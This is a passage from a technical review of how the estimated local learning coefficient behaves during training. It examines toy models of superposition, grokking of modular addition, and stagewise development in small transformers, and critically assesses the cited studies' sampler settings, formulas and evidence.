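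Chen and colleagues looked for these transitions in two sets of runs, each with 1,000 training examples. In the first set, they started from a square with a little noise added, because this makes transitions easier to see, and trained for 4,500 epochs (passes through the data). They show one main example and seven further runs, which they describe as all the runs with a transition from 30 random seeds, so most runs stayed on one plateau.

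In the main example, the arrows rearrange from 4⁺⁺⁻ to 4⁺ and then to the pentagon. These arrangements have losses of 0.153, 0.104 and 0.069. The estimated local learning coefficient, λ̂, jumps at both transitions, and it also jumps at every transition in the other seven runs.

The second set consisted of 400 runs that started from random samples of the posterior at n = 100 and trained for 5,000 epochs. The plateaus again lay at the losses of catalogued arrangements, and plateaus with lower losses had higher λ̂. These starting points are more varied than the squares, but they aren't the usual random initialization, so we can't infer how often ordinary training would follow the same route.

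The values of λ̂ along the runs are less trustworthy than the jumps. Nobody knows in advance which arrangement a run will visit, so Chen and colleagues used a single step size of 0.001 throughout, which is 20 to 2,000 times the hand-tuned step sizes. At the most degenerate squares, the sampler moved to lower loss and λ̂ came out negative. Chen and colleagues argue that the estimates are still in the right order. But when λ̂ rises from negative to positive, part of the rise comes from the sampler no longer escaping to lower loss, not from a change in the volume exponent.

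The paper lists eight distinct transitions. The λ̂ values below are the hand-tuned estimates, and the last column shows whether, according to the paper, the posterior undergoes the same transition at some n.

| Transition | Loss | λ̂ | Bayesian counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.9 → 2.1 | Inconclusive |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.1 → 3.0 | Likely |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 | Inconclusive |
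| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.6 → 3.4 | Likely |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.4 → 5.3 | Likely |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.1 → 5.8 | Likely |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.8 → 7.7 | Likely |
| 5 → 5⁺ | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7.7 → 9.9 | Likely |

In each of the first seven transitions, the model goes from guessing a constant value for one feature to representing that feature. The ReLU alone may explain this. An output that is zero for every input passes back no gradient, so training has almost no way to make it active again. An output with a positive bias still receives a gradient and can learn. This would also help explain why SGD never went from the pentagon to the hexagon in these runs, since the pentagon's sixth output is always zero. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that such regions may be far apart or separated by high barriers.

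### Does each training transition have a Bayesian counterpart?

Chen and colleagues propose that when SGD moves from one arrangement to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The posterior can also make moves that SGD does not, such as the one from pentagon to hexagon.

They tested the hypothesis by plotting the free energy of the two arrangements in each transition and checking whether the curves cross. Six of the eight transitions probably have a counterpart. In the other two, λ̂ increases by only 0.2 and 0.1, far less than the standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.0, and the predicted crossings are at small n, where the approximation is poor. The companion post says the experiments did not falsify the hypothesis.

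However, the test was easy to pass. SGD transitions lower the loss, so the hypothesis mainly requires the LLC to rise. In 151 of the 153 possible pairs of the 18 arrangements, the one with the lower loss also has the higher λ̂. Almost any sequence of loss-lowering transitions between the arrangements would therefore have fitted the hypothesis. A model in which some low-loss solutions had much lower LLCs than higher-loss ones would provide a harder test.

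The order of the transitions is slightly more informative. If a run passes through several arrangements, the crossings could occur in the same order as the run's transitions as n grows. They do in the sequences that Chen and colleagues report, although the crossings for 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ and 4⁺ → 5 are close together.

The predicted sample sizes are uncertain for transitions that involve a square. For 4⁺ → 5, the paper assumes that λ rises by 2 and predicts a crossing at n ≈ 380. But its own estimate of λ for 4⁺ is about 5.8, and the pentagon's exact value is 7, so the rise would be only 1.2 and the crossing would move to about 240.

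Training time is also not simply a proxy for the amount of data. By the paper's figures, the posterior should not favor 5⁺ over the plain pentagon until n is about 1,600, but SGD moved from the pentagon to 5⁺ with 1,000 examples. This is compatible with the hypothesis, which only requires a crossing at some n, but the free energy at the actual dataset size does not predict what SGD will do.

### Replications and later measurements

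A later LessWrong post, *Toy Models of Superposition*, reports reproducing the 2023 results. It then tracks the loss and λ̂ at many levels of sparsity, starting from both optimal and random squares. Varying the sparsity matters because the exact theory assumes that only one feature is active at a time. The post describes the project as hardly complete, with no plans to continue it.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, asked whether the change in free energy also predicts how long a transition takes. The idea comes from chemistry, where a reaction's rate depends exponentially on an energy. Lakkapragada trained 60 toy models for 4,500 iterations each, estimated the LLC at 100 checkpoints per run, and defined a transition as any stretch of the smoothed loss curve that contained at least 10% of the total fall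 in loss.

The fitted line of log time against free-energy change sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards with a simpler detection method that did not smooth the curve, and Lakkapragada called the experiment inconclusive. Chemical reaction rates depend on the height of the barrier between two states, whereas this test used only the free-energy difference between the states. Lakkapragada leaves the problem of estimating the barriers to future work. The result does not undermine the link between λ̂ and the loss steps, but it does not support using free energy to predict when the steps occur.

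The post *When does the local learning coefficient track circuit* disagrees most sharply. It tested λ̂ in toy models of superposition as a detector of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation, and calls the strongest claims for λ̂ as a standalone detector "basically a mirage". This criticism applies to a broader claim than the one Chen and colleagues tested. They already knew which arrangements to look for and could check every jump in λ̂ against the arrows, whereas a standalone detector would have to work without that knowledge.

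The hypothesis about SGD remains unproven. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (January 2026) cites the toy model as verification of the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls the relation to SGD conjectural. The survey *Math for AI safety* (September 2026) has the same reservation.

The polygons occur in a model with two hidden dimensions. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same architecture with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. When the hidden layer is narrow, the trained model represents some features and drops the rest, even though all are equally common and important. As the layer gets wider, the share of represented features rises continuously until it reaches all of them. Guo and colleagues track this transition by that share rather than by the LLC. The change at this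 scale is gradual, unlike the sudden change from one polygon to another, so the clean steps in λ̂ may depend on how few features the small model has.

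## Does the coefficient fall when a network groks modular arithmetic?

In the toy models of superposition, λ̂ rose whenever the loss fell. Singular learning theory suggests that λ̂ should instead fall when a network groks. Such a network first memorizes its training examples, continues to fail on new ones for a long time, and then fairly suddenly learns the general rule. Its training loss is already low before it learns the rule. If the rule needs less precisely set weights than memorization does, learning it should lower λ̂.

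The standard task is addition modulo a prime number p. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by p. For p = 53, the inputs 30 and 40 give 17. There are only p² possible input pairs, or 2,809 for p = 53. Researchers train the network on some of them and keep the rest for validation.

Power and colleagues reported grokking in small transformers in 2022. A year later, Nanda and colleagues analyzed a transformer that had grokked modular addition and found that it represents numbers as points on a circle and adds them by rotation. A network can learn several such circuits, each with a different frequency.

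### Early measurements

A team at a Melbourne hackathon estimated the LLC on this task in October 2023, soon after the first version of the estimator came out. Their networks had one hidden layer. Each input number passed through a learned embedding and its own weight matrix. The network added the two results, applied a smooth nonlinearity, and converted the output into a score for each of the p possible answers.

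For fully trained networks that generalized, λ̂ grew almost exactly linearly with p across five primes, with five training and sampling runs averaged for each. The slope was about twice the theoretical value for a network with one ideal circuit, although every network had learned at least four. The number of circuits had little effect. At the largest prime, estimates for networks with four to seven circuits were within about 10% of one another. The team suggested, but did not test, that the sampler may explore all the solutions that keep at least two circuits working, which would explain the factor of two.

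To study memorization, they replaced addition with a random table in which (a, b) and (b, a) share an answer but the answers otherwise follow no rule, so a network can only memorize them. λ̂ grew roughly as p². For p between 5 and 25, it almost equalled the number of answers to memorize, apart from a constant offset. The fit got worse for larger tables, up to p = 40, which they attributed to the networks being too small to memorize so many answers.

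The memorizing networks had higher estimated coefficients than generalizing networks of the same architecture. Both kinds had nearly converged, so the slope of the loss should have distorted the estimates less than it does mid-training. But the reliable range for memorization ended at p = 25 and overlapped with the range of primes only between 23 and 25, so the evidence for the difference comes mainly from the two growth rates. The comparison is also between two tasks, whereas grokking involves two solutions to the same task.

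The team therefore also tracked λ̂ during training at p = 53. A checkpoint in the middle of training usually has a nonzero gradient, which can make λ̂ negative. To address this, the team computed the gradient at the start of each sampling run and let the sampler move only at right angles to it. The checkpoint has zero gradient along the remaining directions, but it may not be a minimum because the loss can still curve downwards in some of them.

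With this restriction, λ̂ closely followed the validation loss at 25 checkpoints, although the sampler used only training data. One reader of the team's write-up objected that they could find nothing in λ̂ marking the start of generalization in the first five to ten checkpoints, where the validation loss turned from rising to falling. The reader thought the falling training loss might explain why λ̂ was rising.

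### A hundred training runs

Ben Cullen and colleagues repeated the measurement on a much larger scale in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. Their networks have one hidden layer of K neurons, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs. The main experiment used 100 random seeds, with p = 53 and K = 1,024, so each network had 162,816 weights. The networks trained on 40% of the possible sums, with squared-error loss and weak weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero).

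Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy stayed low. During this delay, λ̂ rose to a peak. It then fell as validation accuracy rose sharply, and kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off, until it reached a plateau. Runs with other primes, widths, learning rates and weight decays gave similar curves. These runs are the best evidence that λ̂ falls during grokking in small networks on this task.

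They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvature over all directions. The trace and λ̂ moved together until the end of grokking, and both peaked before validation accuracy rose. Afterwards, the trace began to climb while λ̂ kept falling. Cullen and colleagues propose that weight decay keeps simplifying the network after it has learned to add, which lowers the LLC, and also increases the curvature in the few directions that still matter, which raises the trace.

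The LLC does not depend on curvature, so in principle the two quantities can move apart in this way. However, λ̂ does depend on curvature when the sampler works at a finite temperature. Suppose that the loss rises by ½hw² along some direction, where h is the curvature. Once the chain has settled, this direction adds

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to λ̂. The theoretical contribution is ½ for any positive h. Cullen and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 5, so a direction contributes close to ½ only if its curvature is well above 5/30, or about 0.17. If all the curvatures are far below that, λ̂ is simply three times the trace.

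An invented example with 1,000 curved directions shows that the true LLC need not change at all to produce the observed pattern.

| | Curvatures | Trace | λ̂ | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 directions at 0.1 | 100 | 188 | 500 |
| After | 990 directions at 0.01 and 10 at 20 | 210 | 33 | 500 |

Here most directions flatten and a few get much steeper, so λ̂ falls while the trace doubles. The fall in λ̂ during grokking could have the same cause. If so, the landscape would still have really changed, since random changes to the weights would raise the loss less, but the change would be at the scale of the sampler's steps and not in the volume exponent.

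The sampler's behaviour gives some reason to suspect this. When Cullen and colleagues varied only γ and the step size on a single trained network, λ̂ changed by orders of magnitude. The chains were also short, with 100 burn-in steps and 600 draws at a step size of 10⁻⁴. If a weight has no effect on the loss, noise moves it by about 0.26 in 700 steps of that size, but in a longer chain it could spread to about 0.45 before the pull towards the trained weights balanced the noise. Cullen and colleagues kept the settings fixed across runs and interpreted only relative values.

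### The formulas for memorizing and generalizing networks

Measurements at a single temperature cannot settle whether the exponent itself falls, so an exact calculation would help. Cullen and colleagues derive formulas for quadratic networks and use them to argue that the generalizing solution has the lower LLC. However, the values for their main experiment give the generalizing solution the higher LLC.

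Their formula for generalizing networks counts the independent ways in which the weights can change what the network computes. Each neuron has 2p input weights, because each of the two numbers enters as a list of p digits with a single 1. It also has p output weights, one for each possible answer. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by α and dividing its output weights by α² leaves the output unchanged, which removes one direction. If the neurons are all independent, each contributes 3p − 1 directions, and

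λ = ½K(3p − 1).

The formula for memorizing networks describes an early phase of training in which the input weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights change. The loss is then quadratic in the pK output weights. Cullen and colleagues give a lower bound of ½p(2p − 1) and an upper bound of ½pK for the coefficient.

| Quantity at p = 53, K = 1,024 | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
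| Half the number of weights | 3pK/2 | 81,408 |
| Generalizing network | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |
| Memorizing network, upper bound | ½pK | 27,136 |
| Memorizing network, lower bound | ½p(2p − 1) | 2,782.5 |

The generalizing value is almost three times the upper bound for memorization. The ratio of the two formulas is (3p − 1)/p, which is close to 3 for any large prime p and doesn't depend on K. The generalizing value is only 0.6% below the value for a regular model with the same number of weights, so the formula implies that the network is hardly degenerate.

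For the memorizing solution, the upper bound of 27,136 is the coefficient's exact value. Combinations of squared sums of the inputs can produce any function of the p² questions, so random neurons give independent features as long as there are fewer than p² of them. Here there are 1,024 neurons, and p² is 2,809.

The order is reversed because the two formulas describe different models. One lets all 162,816 weights vary, while the other freezes two thirds of them. Freezing weights removes directions in which the loss could rise, which lowers the count whether or not the network has memorized anything. A fair comparison would let both layers vary at both solutions. The frozen model is also a doubtful stand-in for memorization, because 1,024 fixed features are generally too few to fit about 1,120 training examples exactly.

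Cullen and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. They call the generalizing formula a generic reference value and note that a trained network may break its assumptions and have a lower LLC. If only K_eff of the neurons are effectively distinct, they replace K with K_eff. For the generalizing value to drop below 27,136, K_eff would have to be less than about 344, roughly a third of the neurons. That is conceivable for a network that adds with a few circuits, but they do not report K_eff.

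Even this correction may put the LLC too low, because it assumes that surplus neurons add nothing to it. A neuron whose output weights are all zero contributes nothing to the answer, but changing any of its p output weights would alter the output. It therefore adds p/2 to the LLC, unless other neurons can already produce the same changes. If every surplus neuron added the full p/2, the LLC of the generalizing solution would stay above 27,136 however few neurons computed the answer.

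The generalizing formula also doesn't account for the form of the inputs. It treats the network as a general quadratic function, but on this task the loss depends only on p scores for each of p² questions, or 148,877 numbers. At a smooth solution of the kind the formula assumes, λ can't exceed half of that, about 74,400, so the formula's 80,896 is too high even if all the neurons are independent. Below a width of about 950 this limit does not apply, and the formula is only slightly off. It leaves out one more free direction per neuron, since adding a constant to all the weights for the first number and subtracting it from those for the second does not change the network's output.

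The sampler also uses only the training examples, for which the corresponding limit is just under 30,000. Once both layers can vary, this limit is the same for memorizing and generalizing solutions. A grokked network's lower LLC would have to come from some special structure in its weights, which neither formula describes. The formulas therefore don't prove the claimed order, and the evidence for it comes from the measurements.

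### Growth with the prime and the width

Cullen and colleagues can't compare absolute values, so they test whether the LLC scales as their generalizing formula predicts. Under the formula, the trained network's LLC grows linearly with the prime p at a fixed width K, and linearly with K at a fixed p. They find both relationships, for several widths and several primes.

This result does not specifically support the generalizing formula. The memorizing value ½pK is also linear in p and in K, and so is the total number of weights, 3pK. Any estimate proportional to the number of weights would pass the test.

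Networks of every width tested generalize, but the wider ones have higher LLC estimates. Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network is not just a narrow one with redundant neurons added, because they expect redundant neurons to leave the LLC unchanged. However, a redundant neuron can add up to p/2 to the LLC, as the neuron with zero output weights shows. The LLC could therefore also grow with width if the circuit stayed the same and the extra neurons were idle.

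The 2023 team found that size had a much weaker effect. Their largest network was more than three times as big as their smallest, but its λ̂ was only slightly higher. The two studies used different activation functions and samplers, and neither tested these differences separately, so the linear growth with width may be specific to quadratic networks or to the sampler settings.

The temperature alone makes a numerical test impossible. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 80,896 would require the average loss to rise by about 2,700, but a network that outputs zero for every question has a squared error of only 1 per example. A sampler at this temperature therefore cannot produce that estimate while staying among the nearly optimal networks that the volume exponent describes.

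### Another curve at p = 53

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also measured λ̂ in a plain feedforward network trained on addition modulo 53. They compared it with the complexity measure they were testing, the number of features the network uses.

To count features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then compute each feature's share of the total activation, and the count is the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Ten equally used features give a count of ten, and rarely used features add little.

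Their λ̂ rises early in training and then declines smoothly. The direction agrees with the runs of Cullen and colleagues and supports their result in a different architecture. The feature count drops sharply at about epoch 60, when the network starts to generalize, but λ̂ has no comparable drop there. It would be possible to tell from this λ̂ curve alone that the network was getting simpler, but hard to tell when it had grokked.

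Bereska and colleagues report a correlation of 0.908 between λ̂ and the feature count (p < 0.001), but describe the experiment as preliminary. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because two quantities that both decline over a training run will correlate strongly even if they have little to do with each other, and neighbouring checkpoints are not independent observations.

### Does a lower LLC cause grokking?

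The curves support the claim that in small networks that learn modular addition, λ̂ rises early and is falling by the time the networks generalize. A stronger claim is that networks grok because the generalizing solution has a lower LLC. Under the free energy formula, with equal training losses and about 1,120 training examples, the generalizing region is about e⁷⁰ times as probable if its λ is lower by 10.

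An advantage of that size would explain why a Bayesian learner ends up with the rule, but not the delay, because the posterior for a fixed dataset does not change with training time. Cullen and colleagues also distinguish the two, saying that the LLC ranks the solutions while the optimizer's dynamics determine when a network moves between them.

Cullen and colleagues came closest to a causal test when they varied the learning rate. They measured the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a run, and counted it as zero if the final validation accuracy was below 95%. Higher learning rates made grokking less severe and lowered the peak of λ̂. This fits the idea that large steps keep the network away from solutions with a high LLC. But the learning rate affects nearly everything about a run, including how fast the network leaves the memorizing phase,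 so it could influence λ̂ and the severity of grokking separately. They call the link interpretive.

Whether a network groks also depends on factors that comparing two LLCs leaves out. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, put a bottleneck into an ordinary ReLU network and trained it on modular addition.

| Bottleneck width | Outcome | Median delay in steps |
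|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Cannot fit the training data | – |
| 4 or 8 | Memorizes only | – |
| 16 | Groks | 15,000 |
| 32 | Groks | 7,250 |
| 64 | Groks | 5,500 |
| 128 | Groks | 5,250 |

The networks with bottlenecks of 4 and 8 did not generalize within 50,000 steps. Ranking solutions by LLC helps only if the network can represent both solutions and the optimizer can get from one to the other. Kam and colleagues did not estimate the LLC, so their sweep doesn't show whether the faster networks had a larger gap in λ between the two solutions.

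In a more direct counterexample, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026, *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*) trained a small transformer on half of the sums modulo 97. With a random split, it grokked. They then changed only which sums were in the training set, keeping the architecture, optimizer and number of training examples the same. When (a, b) and (b, a) were always on the same side of the split, grokking disappeared in all ten repetitions.

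The random split makes the task easier because, for about half of the validation questions, the training set contains the same sum with the numbers swapped. The symmetric split keeps both versions of a sum on the same side, so a training set of the same size contains less information about addition. When Tian and colleagues reduced the share of pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%, grokking gradually returned.

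Tian and colleagues used the symmetric split to check other signs that researchers have associated with grokking. The training loss still spiked suddenly, although the network never generalized. Some frequencies still stood out in its weights, though much less clearly than in a network that had grokked. They conclude that such signs can accompany grokking but are not enough to produce it.

They explain grokking by comparing the region of weights that fit the training questions with the region that fit the validation questions. If the two overlap only partly, rather than forming separate basins, a network can enter the first region and take a long time to reach the overlap. In support, they connected pairs of independently trained networks by paths along which the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%, and conjecture that all good solutions form one connected region. However,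 these paths join networks that had already learned to add, so they do not show whether a similar path leads from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one.

Tian and colleagues did not measure λ̂ either, but their symmetric split would make a good control. If λ̂ also rose and then fell on that split, the fall could not be specific to generalization, and a cause such as weight decay flattening the landscape would be more likely. If λ̂ stayed high, the link between a falling λ̂ and learning the rule would be considerably stronger, though still a correlation.

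## How does the coefficient change while a small transformer trains?

When small networks learn modular addition, λ̂ rises to a peak and then falls. A transformer trained on ordinary text has no single rule to discover, and its loss falls fairly smoothly. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers to find out whether the LLC divides training into stages, and whether the network changes recognizably during each one. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones.

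### The two transformers

The first transformer is a language model, which predicts the next token in a text. It has attention layers but none of the feedforward layers (MLPs) that transformers usually have between them. Its vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, so many ordinary words take several tokens, for example h/on/or/able.

The second transformer does linear regression. Each sequence has its own hidden vector t of four random numbers and contains up to eight examples. Each example has four random inputs x and an output y, which is the dot product of t and x plus some noise. The model has to predict each y from its x and the earlier examples. Because t is new in every sequence, the model can't store it in its weights and has to work it out from the examples. Learning from the input without any change to the weights is called in-context learning.

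| | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3,355,016 | 51,717 |
| Layers | 2, attention only | 2, with MLPs |
| Heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Training data | About 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection | 128 million generated sequences |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Weight decay | 0.05 | None |
| Checkpoints analyzed | Mostly every 100 steps | 190 |
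| Training runs | 5 | 5 |

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 sampling chains at each checkpoint. This took about 200 GPU hours, compared with six to train the model. For the regression model, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. The step size was 0.0003, and their other settings correspond to values of about 67 for both the factor nβ and the localization strength γ.

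As in the grokking experiments, the temperature limits how large λ̂ can get. The language model's nβ is about 22, and guessing uniformly among 5,000 tokens gives a loss of 8.5. Unless the perturbed networks do worse than uniform guessing, λ̂ must stay below about 185, although half the number of parameters is almost 1.7 million. The height of the curves is therefore weak evidence of the true λ.

The limit also makes an early rise in λ̂ likely. An untrained network already predicts about as badly as a uniform guess, so random changes to its weights can't raise the loss much. Once training has lowered the loss, the same changes can raise it more. A fall in λ̂ while the loss is level or still falling is harder to explain this way, so it is more informative.

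### Reading stages off the curve

Hoogland and colleagues place a stage boundary wherever the λ̂ curve levels off, meaning that its slope against the logarithm of training time is zero or comes close to zero before growing again. They compute the slope after smoothing the curve with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model.

Each boundary is therefore either a peak or trough, or a pause in a longer rise or fall. Peaks and troughs are in the same place whether time is on a linear or a logarithmic scale. The position of a pause can depend on the time scale, and whether it counts as a boundary depends on how small the slope has to be. Smoothing and checkpoint spacing also affect the boundaries. Once these choices are fixed, the procedure runs automatically.

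The method borrows the idea of Bayesian phase transitions, and Hoogland and colleagues present the link to SGD only as an analogy.

### The language model

The procedure finds five stages in the language model. The table shows the first four.

| Stage | Steps | λ̂ | What appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Rises | Statistics of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rises | Use of position, common longer sequences |
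| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads, in-context learning |

A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens. A model that uses only the current token predicts best when it gives each possible next token a probability equal to how often that token follows the current one in the training data. The language model comes closest to these bigram frequencies around step 900, when its score is 0.3 nats (the unit of the loss) above the best possible value.

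**Longer sequences.** To predict the end of a three-token word, the model has to know which tokens came just before and in what order. Hoogland and colleagues tested whether it uses this information by setting its position signals to zero. This had almost no effect on the loss up to step 900, but increased it afterwards. During LM2, the model's loss on common sequences of three and four tokens also falls greatly relative to its loss on ordinary text at the same position.

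An induction circuit continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a passage repeats the name "Dursley", which is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". A previous-token head in the first layer records at each token which token came before it, so "urs" is marked as following "D". When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer attends to a token that followed an earlier "D", in this case "urs", and predicts it. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described this circuit in 2022.

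In LM2, the heads that will form the induction circuit begin to write to and read from the same directions, before their attention patterns change. Two first-layer heads become previous-token heads over LM3 and LM4, and two second-layer heads become induction heads in LM4. The model then gets better at predicting tokens late in a text than early ones, which Hoogland and colleagues measured as a sign of in-context learning.

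The fall in λ̂ during LM3 has no clear explanation. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may come from interaction between heads, but leave this for later study. The induction circuit seems an unlikely cause, because λ̂ also falls in their one-layer language model, which can't contain that circuit: an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. In the one-layer model, the fall occurs between steps 400 and 900 and is followed by a bump in the loss, as in LM3.

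The fifth stage lasts from step 17,000 to the end of training. The estimates are noisy there, and Hoogland's team found no significant change in the model.

### The regression model

| Stage | Steps | λ̂ | What appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Rises | Best prediction without the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Rises | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Falls | Vanishing weights, worse results on unusually large inputs |
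| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Falls | The same changes, spreading to earlier layers |

The hidden vector t is zero on average, so a model that ignores the examples does best by always predicting zero. Its expected squared error is 4.125, of which 0.125 is unavoidable noise. Shortly after LR1 ends, the average square of the model's predictions has dropped to 0.1, so the model has roughly learned to predict zero. The language model similarly learned token pairs before it learned to use the wider context.

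In LR2, the model learns to use the examples, but not equally well at all positions. When its predictions early in the sequence begin to improve, those late in the sequence temporarily get worse. The benefit from the later examples stops growing around step 23,000, while the benefit from the first few keeps growing for the rest of training.

The longest fall in λ̂ comes next and lasts 280,000 steps, more than half of the training run. During this fall, the loss on typical sequences improves only a little, and the model gets worse at sequences whose inputs have more than about three times the usual variance. These sequences are so rare in training that they barely affect the loss.

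### What becomes simpler?

Hoogland and colleagues found that several parts of the regression model come to have little effect during training, which they call collapse. The clearest case is in layer normalization, a step that rescales the network's activity and then multiplies each of its 64 dimensions by a learned weight. In the last normalization step before the output, a large share of these weights go to zero during LR3 and LR4, and the prediction then depends on only a few dimensions. In LR4, the collapse spreads to earlier normalization steps, especially the one before the first attention layer.

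Other parts of the model had started to collapse towards the end of LR2. The model first encodes its inputs and outputs in five independent directions, but one of these shrinks until it explains only 2.9% of the variance, compared with about 24% for each of the others. Some attention heads stop responding to content and always attend to the same relative position, such as the previous token. The regression model was trained without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units), so neither can have caused the collapse.

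If a dimension's weight is zero, other weights connected to it may no longer affect the output. Hoogland and colleagues therefore argue that collapse lowers the LLC. They say that for two consecutive linear layers, if the first matrix loses rank, the weights in the second that act on the lost directions no longer affect the output, and the LLC falls by half the number of those weights.

This rule overstates the fall even in a deep linear network. In the network with two 3 × 3 matrices from the tests on DLNs, if the second matrix is invertible and the first drops from rank 3 to rank 0, the LLC stays at 4.5. The rule predicts a fall to 0, because all nine weights of the second matrix become irrelevant. It counts the weights that become free but leaves out the ones that become constrained. In a layer with more outputs than inputs, collapse may still lower the LLC, but by less than the rule predicts.

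The estimate λ̂ could also fall when λ does not. A weight close to zero passes on little of the noise that the sampler adds to the weights before it, so the loss rises less. Hoogland and colleagues note that their argument requires weights that are exactly zero in the limit, that collapse may not account for the whole fall, and that they haven't shown a causal link.

The free energy formula does not fully explain the fall either. At equal loss, an ideal Bayesian learner would prefer the more degenerate solution from the start. Hoogland's team considers these stages an open problem.

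### A transformer that sorts lists

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies a case where it is easier to see what the network simplifies. The transformer has one attention layer with two heads and no MLP. It receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50 in random order and has to write them out from smallest to largest.

The next number is the smallest one in the list that is larger than the number the model has just written. A head can produce it by attending most strongly to numbers slightly above the current one, then copying the number it attends to into the output. Urdshals and Urdshals could see which numbers each head copies by multiplying its weight matrices.

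The model learns to sort within the first few hundred steps, while λ̂ rises quickly. At first, both heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers, and the loss and λ̂ stay roughly level. The heads then divide the numbers between them, each copying its own blocks, and both λ̂ and the loss fall. The two usually move in opposite directions in the toy models of superposition, so their falling together here is good evidence that λ̂ does more than mirror the loss.

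Weight decay might have caused the division by shrinking weights that the model doesn't need, so Urdshals and Urdshals trained a model without it. λ̂ still fell a long way between steps 1,985 and 10,066 while the loss improved further, but the heads divided the numbers less cleanly. The ranks of the heads' combined matrices, a simpler measure of complexity, did not fall without weight decay.

Two further variants help to test whether the division causes the fall:

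- **One head.** A single head has nobody to share the numbers with, but λ̂ still fell slightly. So at least some of the fall can have another cause.
- **Noisy lists.** When the sorted lists in the training data sometimes had neighbouring numbers swapped, the heads did not divide the numbers and λ̂ did not fall.

The result also depends on how far apart the numbers are. In the standard lists, neighbouring numbers in sorted order differ by 4.7 on average. Urdshals and Urdshals also trained a model on lists with an average gap of 2.2. Its heads first divided the numbers between them, but one head's share kept shrinking and λ̂ kept falling. Eventually one head copied all the numbers, while the other weakly suppressed them. This behaviour, called copy suppression, made the model slightly more confident in its correct answers.

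This model ended with a considerably lower λ̂ than the standard one. The sampler settings differed, but this model's had a weaker pull towards the trained weights, which would normally raise λ̂. Part of the gap may come from its easier lists. As λ̂ fell, the model got worse at sorting lists with wider gaps. The regression transformer also got worse at unusual inputs while its λ̂ fell. A falling λ̂ can therefore mean that a network is specializing in its training distribution, so it is not evidence that the network will generalize more widely.

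Further training could turn a model with divided heads into one with copy suppression, but not the other way round. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that copy suppression is harder to leave because its λ̂ is lower. They also give an explanation that doesn't involve the LLC, which is that one head's share of the numbers can shrink gradually to nothing, while the reverse change has no such gradual path.

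### How well do the boundaries match the changes?

Hoogland and colleagues first divided the training runs into stages using λ̂, then looked for changes in each stage. They report about seven kinds of indicator for the language model, including scores for token pairs, longer sequences and induction, and about a dozen for the regression model. They did not compare the result with randomly placed boundaries. Many properties of a network change during training, so with enough indicators, some will change near almost any boundary.

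The most convincing match between a boundary in the λ̂ curve and changes in behavior is at step 900. At that step, the language model is closest to the pair statistics, starts to depend on position and begins to improve on longer sequences. The one-layer model changes in the same three ways at the same checkpoint, which is also a boundary in its λ̂ curve. But it also has a boundary at around step 400, where Hoogland's team did not identify a change.

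Other matches are less exact. The previous-token heads develop across the boundary between LM3 and LM4, and the collapse in the regression model starts before λ̂ falls. Some changes happen in the middle of a stage. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, for example, the regression model's predictions for unusually scaled inputs shrink towards zero. By step 23,000, they have recovered for moderately unusual inputs.

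The stage boundaries recur when the random seed changes. All five language models go through LM1 to LM4, though in three of them the last stage splits into two or more. All five regression models go through LR1 to LR5 with very little variation. Hoogland and colleagues show only the loss and λ̂ for these extra runs, so the evidence that the stages match internal structure comes mainly from one run in each setting.

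The loss curve alone clearly shows the regression model's boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000, but not its later two or the language model's boundaries. The curvature of the loss, measured by the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, marks only one of the four regression boundaries. The curvature starts falling at about step 20,000, while λ̂ is still rising, and starts rising again at about step 120,000, while λ̂ is falling.

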